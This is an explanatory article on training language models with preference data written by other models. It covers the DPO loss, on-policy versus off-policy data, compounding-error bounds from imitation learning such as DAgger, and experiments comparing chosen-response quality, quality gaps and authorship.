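# Compounding errors when preference data comes from other models than the one being trained

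## Preference training on responses written by other models

Many language models go through preference optimization late in training. The model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. Often the model being trained wrote neither response, because developers took both from other language models or from a dataset assembled earlier for a different model. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and the answer depends on how language models write and what the training adjusts.

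### From tokens to preference pairs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes the prompt and everything written so far (together, the prefix), gives every possible next token a probability, and draws one. That token joins the prefix and the process repeats. Seen as a rule for picking next tokens, the model is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The probability that a policy $\pi$ gives to a whole response $y$ of $n$ tokens, for a prompt $x$, is a product:

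$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

These products get tiny. A response of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about $10^{-29}$. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum over tokens.

After pre-training on a large body of text, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the log-probability of those responses. This log-probability is a sum over tokens, so SFT amounts to next-token prediction. At every position, the model receives the stored response up to that point (the prefix), and training raises the probability of the token that came next. The prefix always comes from whoever wrote the stored response during training, but in use it comes from the model, mistakes included. This difference leads to the worry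 about compounding error, that one mistake leads to states where further mistakes are more likely.

SFT only trains the model to copy responses. A preference pair adds a comparison between two responses to the same prompt. A person, a strong language model or a reward model (a network trained to score responses) labels one response "chosen" and the other "rejected".

### The DPO loss

The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on the pairs, then have the policy write new responses and train it to write ones that score higher. They also penalize the policy for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which requires neither a separate reward model nor new responses from the policy. DPO is the main method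 discussed here.

The derivation is short. For any reward $r(x,y)$, the policy that best trades reward against drift has a known form: $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for that response, plus a leftover term, $\beta\log Z(x)$. The standard Bradley-Terry model of preferences uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone. Let $\Delta_\theta(y)$ be the log-ratio of a response, meaning its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model:

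$$\Delta_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
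- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with parameters $\theta$ that training changes.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model from which the policy starts.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference model.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

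Suppose the prompt is "Name the capital of Australia", the chosen response is "It is Canberra", and the rejected response is "It is Sydney". The reference model gives "It" a probability of 0.5, then "is" 0.8, and then "Canberra" 0.25 and "Sydney" 0.5. The chosen response therefore has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.20, so the wrong answer is more likely. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $-\log 0.5=0.693$.

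After some updates, the policy gives the chosen response 0.15 and the rejected one 0.10. The log-ratios are $\log 1.5=0.405$ and $\log 0.5=-0.693$, a difference of 1.099. With $\beta=0.1$, the input to the logistic function is 0.110, its output is 0.527, and the loss is 0.640. With $\beta=1$, the same shift would bring the loss down to 0.288, leaving less loss to reduce by moving further.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. If the policy had moved to 0.06 for the chosen response and 0.04 for the rejected one, the ratios would be 0.6 and 0.2, and the loss would again be 0.640, even though the chosen response had become less likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes this pattern in DPO, where both probabilities fall but the rejected response's falls further. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen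 response's probability.

The DPO loss doesn't depend on which model wrote a response. It uses four numbers per pair, the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model, and these can be computed for any text. However, each log-probability is a sum over tokens, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it in the stored response. The policy generates no text during DPO training. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, point out that the various preference methods would in theory reach the same best policy, but only with unlimited computation and data that cover every response that matters. Real training has neither, so the source of the data can affect the result.

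### On-policy, off-policy, offline and online

On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data are responses from any other source. The terms offline and online refer to when the data are collected. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training samples and labels new responses as the model changes. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline algorithms that use the same loss function and prompts and differ only in where the responses come from.

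Offline preference data can come entirely from the starting checkpoint of the model being trained. For example, a developer can have that checkpoint write several responses to each prompt, score them, save the best and worst as pairs, and then train on the saved file.

Papers disagree on whether responses saved from the starting checkpoint count as on-policy. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) counts them as on-policy, though it notes in a footnote that the reinforcement-learning literature is usually stricter. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the stricter definition, under which the saved responses become off-policy as soon as training changes the policy, because it then differs from the checkpoint that generated them.

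| Who wrote the responses | When | Timing | Broad usage | Strict usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | Before training | Offline | Off-policy | Off-policy |
| The starting checkpoint | Before training | Offline | On-policy | Off-policy |
| The current policy | During training | Online | On-policy | On-policy |

Other papers use terms such as "off-policy" and "online" even more loosely. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes off-policy training as training on a static dataset, which conflates who wrote the responses with when they were collected. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the field has no unified definition of online and offline, and that some researchers even class RLHF as offline when its reward model stays fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence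 of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) classes iterative DPO, which collects a new batch of responses after each round of training, as only partially online.

The distinction between on-policy data and online training matters because the results for each apply to different remedies. Li and Khashabi report a gain from on-policy data sampled from the starting checkpoint, while Tang and colleagues report a gain from online training, in which the policy generates new responses throughout.

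Guo and colleagues distinguish two mismatches. The first exists before training begins, because the model that wrote the data differs from the starting checkpoint. The second grows during training as the policy moves away from that checkpoint, even when the checkpoint wrote every response. To test for the first mismatch, they compared the log-probabilities that GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model, gave to its own summaries and to summaries from Google's newer PaLM 2 S. GPT-2 Large gave the PaLM 2 S summaries much lower log-probabilities. This is a single and rather extreme pairing, so it shows that the mismatch exists but gives little indication of how large it usually is.

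### How other models' responses enter a dataset

In the original DPO recipe, by Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model writes both responses in each pair. They note that in practice people would like to reuse public datasets. When the model that produced a dataset is unavailable, they suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses to move it closer to the data. This reduces the initial mismatch but does not address the later drift.

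The best-known dataset drawn from a pool of models is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which contains responses to 63,967 prompts. For each prompt, four models chosen at random from a pool of 17 wrote responses. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Bard to open models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, seeing all four responses to a prompt at once to keep its scoring consistent. The scores yield about 340,000 pairs. Pools have since grown, and the one in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) has 30 models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

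Other developers pair a chosen response from a stronger model with a rejected response from the model being trained. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) build such pairs with chosen responses from GPT-4o or a larger open model, though in some versions a reward model decides which response is chosen. Half the responses in this kind of data are on-policy, and DPO lowers the probability of that half.

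The chosen and rejected responses can also come from two outside models that stay the same regardless of which model is being trained. In Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset, GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses and LLaMA-13B wrote the rejected ones.

Some preference data is reused to train models that didn't write the responses. A single 52-billion-parameter model wrote most of the responses in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, so they are off-policy for any other model. Researchers can also reuse responses without their labels. Sun and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's responses but relabeled them with the preference model PairRM, which they also used to label the new on-policy responses. This kept differences in labeling from affecting the comparison between the two sources of responses.

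The most obvious reason to train on other models' responses is that human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and a fixed dataset can serve many training runs. A fixed dataset also lets developers compute the reference model's log-probabilities once in advance, which Lambert says halves peak memory use. On-policy training requires new samples and labels for each new model, or at every step if it is online.

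Another reason to use other models' responses is quality, since a small model may seldom write an answer as good as GPT-4's, however many times it tries. A pool of models also gives more varied responses. Li and Khashabi cite reports that a model's own samples for a prompt tend to open with the same words, which leaves less to compare. But if one family of models always wins, the model being trained can pick up that family's style and ignore the substance. Cui and colleagues saw this risk early and put models of several sizes from the same family into the pool, so that similar styles would appear at different levels of quality. A dataset that pairs GPT-4 with LLaMA-13B in every comparison lacks this protection.

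### How researchers measure the result

Much of the evidence comes as a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates how often it would prefer the tested model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo, and a regression removes the effect of differing lengths. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model itself to be brief or wordy, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

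Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the policy, used as a classifier, ranks the chosen response higher. In the Canberra example, the policy ranks the pair correctly because the chosen response has the higher log-ratio. The policy doesn't have to generate any text for this measurement.

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial test prompts that produce a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues compute it on 100 responses to prompts from the AdvBench test set. GPT-4o grades the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a successful attack.

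### Three views of the mismatch

Tajwar et al. and Tang et al. argue that sampling from the model being trained generally gives better results than using a fixed set of responses. Pan, Cai et al. (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, which would make their source less important. Li and Khashabi argue that the best source depends on the task, while Sun et al. argue that it depends on the model and how far its training has come.

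## The case that a model must be trained on its own mistakes

The argument for sampling from the model being trained is older than preference optimization and comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying a demonstrator. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a learner that steers a car in a video game. A person drives some laps, and the learner fits a rule that turns screen images into steering angles. The rule predicts the person's steering well, even on images left out of training. But the car leaves the road three or four times a lap when the rule controls it, and no amount of extra recorded driving fixes this.

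The person drove near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain almost no images from the edge. A small steering error moves the car toward the edge, where the images are unfamiliar and another error is more likely. This difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use is called covariate shift.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give an example closer to language modeling. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so a model that learns from drivers and receives its own previous action as an input learns to repeat that action. If it brakes once by mistake, it may keep braking. A language model has this feedback at every token, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next.

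### How one error becomes many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total loss from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, the expert is never wrong, and the loss is the number of steps the learner gets wrong. The learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in states that the expert reaches, and after its first error it gets every later step wrong.

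The learner is then wrong at step $t$ if it has made an error at any step up to $t$, which has probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Adding these up gives the expected number of wrong steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big]\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}\quad\text{when } T\varepsilon \text{ is small}$$

If the learner repairs every error at once, the expected number is only $T\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the two cases compare as follows:

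| Steps ($T$) | Wrong steps, no recovery | Wrong steps, immediate repair | Upper bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 300 | 41.0 | 0.3 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

Lengthening a task from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. The growth slows in very long tasks because the learner can make at most one mistake per step.

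The upper bound in the last column holds more generally. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it for any task whose cost per step lies between 0 and 1:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ is the learner and $\pi^*$ is the expert, who may now have costs too. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, it visits only states the expert would have reached, so its error rate is the rate measured in training, $\varepsilon$. The chance of at least one error in $T$ steps is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$. An error can add at most 1 to the cost of each of at most $T$ steps, so the expected extra cost is at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

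The bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, use a task called CLIFF, in which one wrong action sends the learner to a state it can never leave. If $T=100$ and the learner fails at the first step one time in ten but is perfect everywhere else, its average error rate in the expert's states is 0.001. Its expected number of wrong steps is 10, the full $T^2\varepsilon$. Swamy and colleagues prove that this worst case applies to every method that only matches the expert's actions in the expert's states, including behavioral cloning, which is ordinary supervised training on recorded actions.

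Ross and colleagues also cite an earlier example from sequence prediction by Kääriäinen (2006), in which a model learns to predict the next output from the previous correct one but then has to predict from its own outputs. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, his formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes, close to the 4.9 above. SFT on stored responses works the same way, so the concern applies to it almost directly.

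The error rate fits language less well because the bound counts any disagreement with the expert as an error. In language, several next words are usually acceptable, and even two samples from the same model soon differ. Analyses that use log-loss, which SFT minimizes, can avoid the quadratic bound.

### DAgger and the chance of recovery

If the learner goes wrong because it meets unfamiliar states, the obvious remedy is to train it in the states it actually reaches. Ross and Bagnell first did this with a separate policy for each step. They ran the policies learned so far, let the expert take over, and trained the next policy on what the expert did. Each policy therefore encountered the same kind of states in training as in use, but a long task required many policies.

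Ross and colleagues replaced this with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains a single policy:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy on the recording.
2. Run the policy and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states. These answers become training labels, but the expert doesn't take over the controls.
4. Add the new labels to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

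At the end, the developer keeps whichever policy does best in validation. In early rounds, the expert may also take some randomly chosen steps. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents this as a safety measure while the learner is still unreliable. Ross and colleagues had a different reason. A poor early policy visits states that a better one would never see, and labels for those states are of little use. In their experiments, the simple version without this mixing often worked best.

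Bagnell reports that in the driving game, DAgger quickly brought failures per lap close to zero with the same number of expert labels. This is the best practical evidence for the view, since only the states differed.

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much damage one mistake can do. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in its *own* states, then

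$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

To see why, suppose the learner acts for some number of steps and the expert finishes the task. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected cost only if the learner errs in that step, and then by at most $u$. Going from a run by the expert alone to a run by the learner alone takes $T$ such moves, so the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u=1$ and the earlier numbers, this bound is 0.1.

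Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly $uT$ rounds of DAgger, at least one of the policies satisfies this bound plus a constant. The error rate in the bound is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve over all the states collected. If the model is too weak to do well in those states, asking the expert doesn't help much.

The condition that $u$ stays small is known as recoverability, and training a model on its own mistakes is useful only when it holds. In a task that Swamy and colleagues call LOOP, the expert can undo any mistake in one step, so $u$ is 1 and the accumulated error grows linearly. In CLIFF nobody can undo a mistake, so $u$ is about $T$ and the bound is again quadratic. They also prove that in such tasks even an expert who answers every question can't keep the accumulated error from growing quadratically, unless the learner's mistakes become rarer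 as the task gets longer.

Text has features of both tasks. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) describe generation as a tree in which the model can only append tokens, so after a wrong token it never returns to the prefix it should have had. They doubt that the usual argument about learning to recover applies to language models unless the model has some way to backtrack.

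I think this doubt goes a little too far, because $u$ measures cost, not position. If a response ends at "It is Sydney", the mistake stands, but if the model has room to continue, it can still give the right city. How much the correction reduces the cost depends on whether the judge grades the final answer or the whole text.

### When copying works anyway

Practitioners often find that plain cloning works, which is hard to square with the worst case. Spencer and colleagues explain this by sorting imitation problems into three regimes:

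| Regime | Can the learner match the expert exactly? | Does the expert visit all the states the learner visits? | Extra cost of plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | At most the smaller of $TCu\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$ |
| Hard | No | No | Up to order $T^2\varepsilon$ |

$C$ is the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit a state. In the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues keep error growth linear using the old recordings and a simulator, without asking the expert anything new. Only the hard regime requires the expert's continued help. They also found that the field's common benchmarks were all easy and that plain cloning performed excellently on them. The later paper *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives another condition under which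 a learner that can't match the expert still avoids quadratic error growth.

A small model trained on GPT-4's responses probably can't match them exactly, which rules out the easy regime. Using writers of mixed ability helps meet the other requirement, because weak models supply flawed prefixes and sometimes good continuations of them. But $C$ can get very large in text. If the policy gives each token in some response 1.05 times the probability the data's writer gave it, the ratio after 100 tokens is about 131. With $u=1$ and $T=100$, the Goldilocks bound is then no better than the quadratic one.

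### From demonstrations to preferences

So far the learner has copied an expert. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show whether the same problem arises when the learner learns from preferences.

Suppose a model completes the sentence "The (A) orbits around the (B)" by filling each blank with Earth, Sun or Moon. The data contain one preference pair, in which "The Moon orbits around the Earth" is preferred to "The Moon orbits around the Sun". The model usually fills the first blank with Moon, but with probability 0.1 it chooses Earth. This error represents the mistakes that remain after training because of too little data, imperfect optimization or a limited model.

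A non-repairing policy always fills the second blank with "Earth". A repairing policy writes "Earth" after "Moon" but "Sun" after "Earth". If the first word is mistakenly "Earth", the non-repairing policy produces "The Earth orbits around the Earth", while the repairing policy produces the true sentence "The Earth orbits around the Sun".

In the original example, both policies give the rejected sentence a probability of 0, which has no finite logarithm. To keep the terms in the DPO loss finite, suppose each policy follows its rule 99% of the time and swaps Earth and Sun the other 1%. Both policies then give the chosen sentence a probability of $0.9\times0.99=0.891$ and the rejected one $0.9\times0.01=0.009$. If the reference model gives each sentence 0.45, the log-ratios are $\log(0.891/0.45)=0.683$ and $\log(0.009/0.45)=-3.912$. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is 0.490 for both policies.

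The two policies have the same loss because they differ only in what they write after Earth, and neither stored sentence begins with Earth. The loss doesn't depend on how often a policy makes the first-word error, because both stored sentences begin with Moon and the probability of Moon cancels. A policy that wrote Earth first half the time would also have a loss of 0.490.

Sampling separates the policies immediately. In 1,000 fresh sentences, the expected counts are:

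| Sentence | Non-repairing policy | Repairing policy |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon orbits around the Earth | 891 | 891 |
| The Moon orbits around the Sun | 9 | 9 |
| The Earth orbits around the Earth | 99 | 1 |
| The Earth orbits around the Sun | 1 | 99 |

The count of 99 would typically vary by about 9 in either direction by chance, which is far too little to confuse the two. Even a set of 20 samples from the non-repairing policy would include "The Earth orbits around the Earth" at least once about 88% of the time.

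However, preference training on a model's own samples may teach it to avoid a mistake without teaching it how to recover from one. A DAgger expert would supply the word "Sun" after "The Earth orbits around the", whereas a preference judge can only rank sentences that the policy has written. The non-repairing policy writes the repaired sentence about once in 1,000 samples, and never in the original version. The judge can still mark "The Earth orbits around the Earth" as worse than "The Moon orbits around the Earth". Training on that pair makes the policy less likely to write "Earth" first, and less likely to repeat it if it does, but doesn't directly make "Sun" more likely.

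### What is theorem and what is analogy

The quadratic bound, its tightness and the linear bound under recoverability are theorems about imitation. In the orbits example, the losses must be equal under any loss function that uses only the probabilities of the stored sentences. But no theorem here shows that the harm from DPO grows with the square of a response's length. Swamy and colleagues' example, which they call simple and informal, has only two steps. They say longer tasks make things worse because there are more chances to deviate, which is plausible, but they don't say how quickly.

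The 2024 paper also describes the problem as fundamental to all offline approaches, citing the 2021 paper on imitation. But the lower bound in the 2021 paper concerns learners that match an expert's actions, so it doesn't directly cover DPO. The 2024 paper's experiments don't settle the question either, because they compare its method with reward-model methods on simulated control tasks, and both learn from fresh behavior.

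DPO differs from cloning in two ways that matter for the bound. It compares whole responses, so its loss contains no per-token error rate to substitute for $\varepsilon$. DPO also has no expert, since the chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one.

The trained policy also depends on the reference model. If the reference model already writes "Sun" after "Earth", the trained policy may well keep doing so. The orbits example leaves this out because it compares two finished policies and doesn't cover which one training would produce. But training may not preserve the reference model's behavior. The DPO loss measures drift only on the stored responses, so it has no term for what the model writes after a prefix that doesn't appear in them. Training on other sentences changes parameters that the model also uses after that prefix, which could make what it writes there better or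 worse.

A harder objection comes from the 2025 paper, whose authors include Swamy and also Bagnell, a co-author of the original bound. They prove that, under idealized conditions, RLHF with a reward model learned from the stored pairs ends at the same policy as DPO. The conditions are that reward models and policies can represent the same preferences, that optimization is exact, and that the policy class contains the best policies. The result holds however poorly the stored pairs cover the possible responses. Sampling from the policy creates no new human judgments, and a reward model fitted to the old pairs can only pass on what it learned from them. (In their experiments online training still did better, so some condition must fail in practice.)

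In the orbits example, fresh samples are only as useful as the judge. The single stored pair contains nothing about sentences that begin with Earth. Swamy and colleagues hope that any "post-Copernican" preference model could tell the two policies apart, but it would need knowledge from outside the pair, perhaps from pre-training. A person or a strong language model labeling the new sentences would have such knowledge. The classical argument assumes this knowledge, because the DAgger expert always knows the right action.

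### Missing prefixes and fresh batches

The orbits example applies to any fixed dataset that lacks the mistaken prefix, including one the model wrote itself. If the reference model had written the stored sentences, with the same first-word error of 0.1, both sentences in a pair would begin with Moon 81% of the time. With four responses to the prompt, there would be a 66% chance that none began with Earth. A weaker outside model that often wrote Earth first could supply the missing prefix sooner.

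*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes ineffective off-policy learning to the shift between datasets "generated by different models" and a policy that keeps changing. This combines two mismatches that Guo and colleagues distinguish, one because the data comes from another model and one because the policy changes during training. Sampling the dataset from the starting checkpoint removes only the first. However, a large sample of a model's own responses does contain each mistake about as often as the model makes it, while outside data may contain that mistake far more often or not at all.

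The proportions change as training goes on, and a file saved at the start won't contain the policy's new mistakes. Swamy and colleagues therefore suggest in a footnote, without testing it, that repeated DPO with frequently collected batches of preferences would probably mitigate the problem. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If each batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the target and generates data with better coverage, which reduces the error of the next update. A small batch has no such guarantee, and it can also miss rare mistakes. An error that occurs on average once in 1,000 responses is absent from a batch of 1,000 about 37% of the time.

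## The case that response quality matters more than authorship

Imitation theory focuses on which prefixes the training data contain, but some researchers think the quality of the responses matters more than who wrote them. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put more weight on the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses.

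### What DPO aims for

Suppose the chosen responses to a prompt come from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and the rejected ones come independently from another, $\pi_l$. Pan and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by the ratio of the response's frequency among the chosen responses to its frequency among the rejected ones, raised to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 10, so a response that is twice as common among the chosen gets a factor of 1,024 before normalization.

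The formula assumes unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution. Authorship affects the result only through what the two sources tend to write. But the ratio is undefined for responses that neither source ever writes, and imitation theorists worry about those responses.

A related theorem covers the common setup where the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. When $\beta$ is small, DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with almost equal force. The downward push averages to zero over the policy's own samples because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. This leaves roughly SFT on the chosen responses, plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the paper's test on UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 12.7% to 37.6%, while plain SFT raised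 it to 35.8%.

This theorem doesn't help anyone who wants to dismiss compounding error. SFT on another model's responses is the setting that the imitation bounds describe.

### Varying the two sides of the pair

Pan and colleagues' main experiments start from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on different combinations of them. The prompts came from Open Assistant 2 (4,603 prompts) and UltraFeedback (41,633). The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent.

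| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen responses from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected responses moved the score by at most 2.9. The gain from better chosen responses was smaller on most other benchmarks, including 3.4 points on MMLU (general knowledge) and about 1 point each on GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

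Improving the chosen response also widens its gap to the rejected one, so the table alone can't separate the two effects. Pan and colleagues therefore built pairs with the same chosen responses but different gaps. Widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, while improving the chosen responses with the gap held about constant added 7.1 to 8.7.

These results show that chosen quality has a large effect, but they don't compare it with authorship. For that, Pan and colleagues replaced some of the rejected responses with samples from the model being trained:

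| Average reward of chosen responses | No on-policy data | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 (better) | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| −4.18 (worse) | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

They conclude that exposure bias, their name for the mismatch in prefixes, might not be essential. On-policy data added less than 2 points when the chosen responses were poor, so it didn't make up for their low quality.

The experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion that response quality matters more than authorship. With good chosen responses, adding a small share of on-policy data improved results by 4.9 points, more than any gap effect they measured. They kept that share to at most 20% because earlier work had linked heavy use of on-policy data to unstable training, and the chosen responses never came from the model being trained. Testing whether authorship matters would require chosen responses of equal quality from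 that model and from other sources. The gain was also larger on open-ended chat than on GSM8K (1.4 points), which doesn't fit Li and Khashabi's hypothesis that on-policy data mostly helps where answers are right or wrong.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, also found that higher-quality chosen responses help. They had the reference model write several responses per prompt and used the highest-scoring one as the new chosen response. The resulting model beat one trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs 52.7% of the time, and a second round raised this to 58.6%. But the model had written the new responses itself, so quality and authorship changed together. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, recommend high-scoring responses, moderate score gaps and a mix of the model's own and outside responses. These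 choices raised the average over six benchmarks by 2.46 points.

### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues claim that a model can learn a lot from responses worse than its own, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one in some informative way. They call this difference in quality the delta. If they are right, the quality of the chosen response doesn't set a ceiling on the model's.

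Their clearest test uses a quantity that anyone can count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. Geng and colleagues then trained it on responses with only two or three:

| Training | Headings per response afterward |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
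| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model toward the number of headings in the data. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the paired responses and far past both, until nearly every word was a heading. The last two rows show that DPO does not add headings regardless of the pairs. The result also shows a weakness of learning from differences, which is that a pair doesn't specify how far the model should move.

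In a test of general ability, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model from the same family raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but none of the chosen responses came from a better model.

The main experiment starts from the same Tülu 3 8B checkpoint that Pan and colleagues used. In the original preference data, described in *Tulu 3* (2024), strong models wrote the responses and GPT-4o rated them. Geng and colleagues kept the roughly 271,000 prompts but had one small model write every chosen response and a still smaller one write every rejected response. They labeled the larger model's response as better without using a judge, and these labels agreed with GPT-4o's preference 80.5% of the time.

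| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | 63.0 |

Training on data from the best small-model pair matched training on the original data on average across 11 benchmarks, even though GPT-4o rated the small models' chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. None of the small-model data came from the model being trained, whereas about 7% of the original preference pairs included a response from that model. This is probably the best evidence that a model can learn from other models' responses without much loss.

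Qwen 2.5 3B was about level with the trained model on average, but "weak" is misleading for competition mathematics, where it scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark against the trained model's 31.2. Some of the gain there could come from learning from a stronger model's responses. The Llama pair is a cleaner case because the model that wrote its chosen responses scored 75.7 on GSM8K, slightly below the trained model's 76.0. Training still raised the trained model's score to 81.5.

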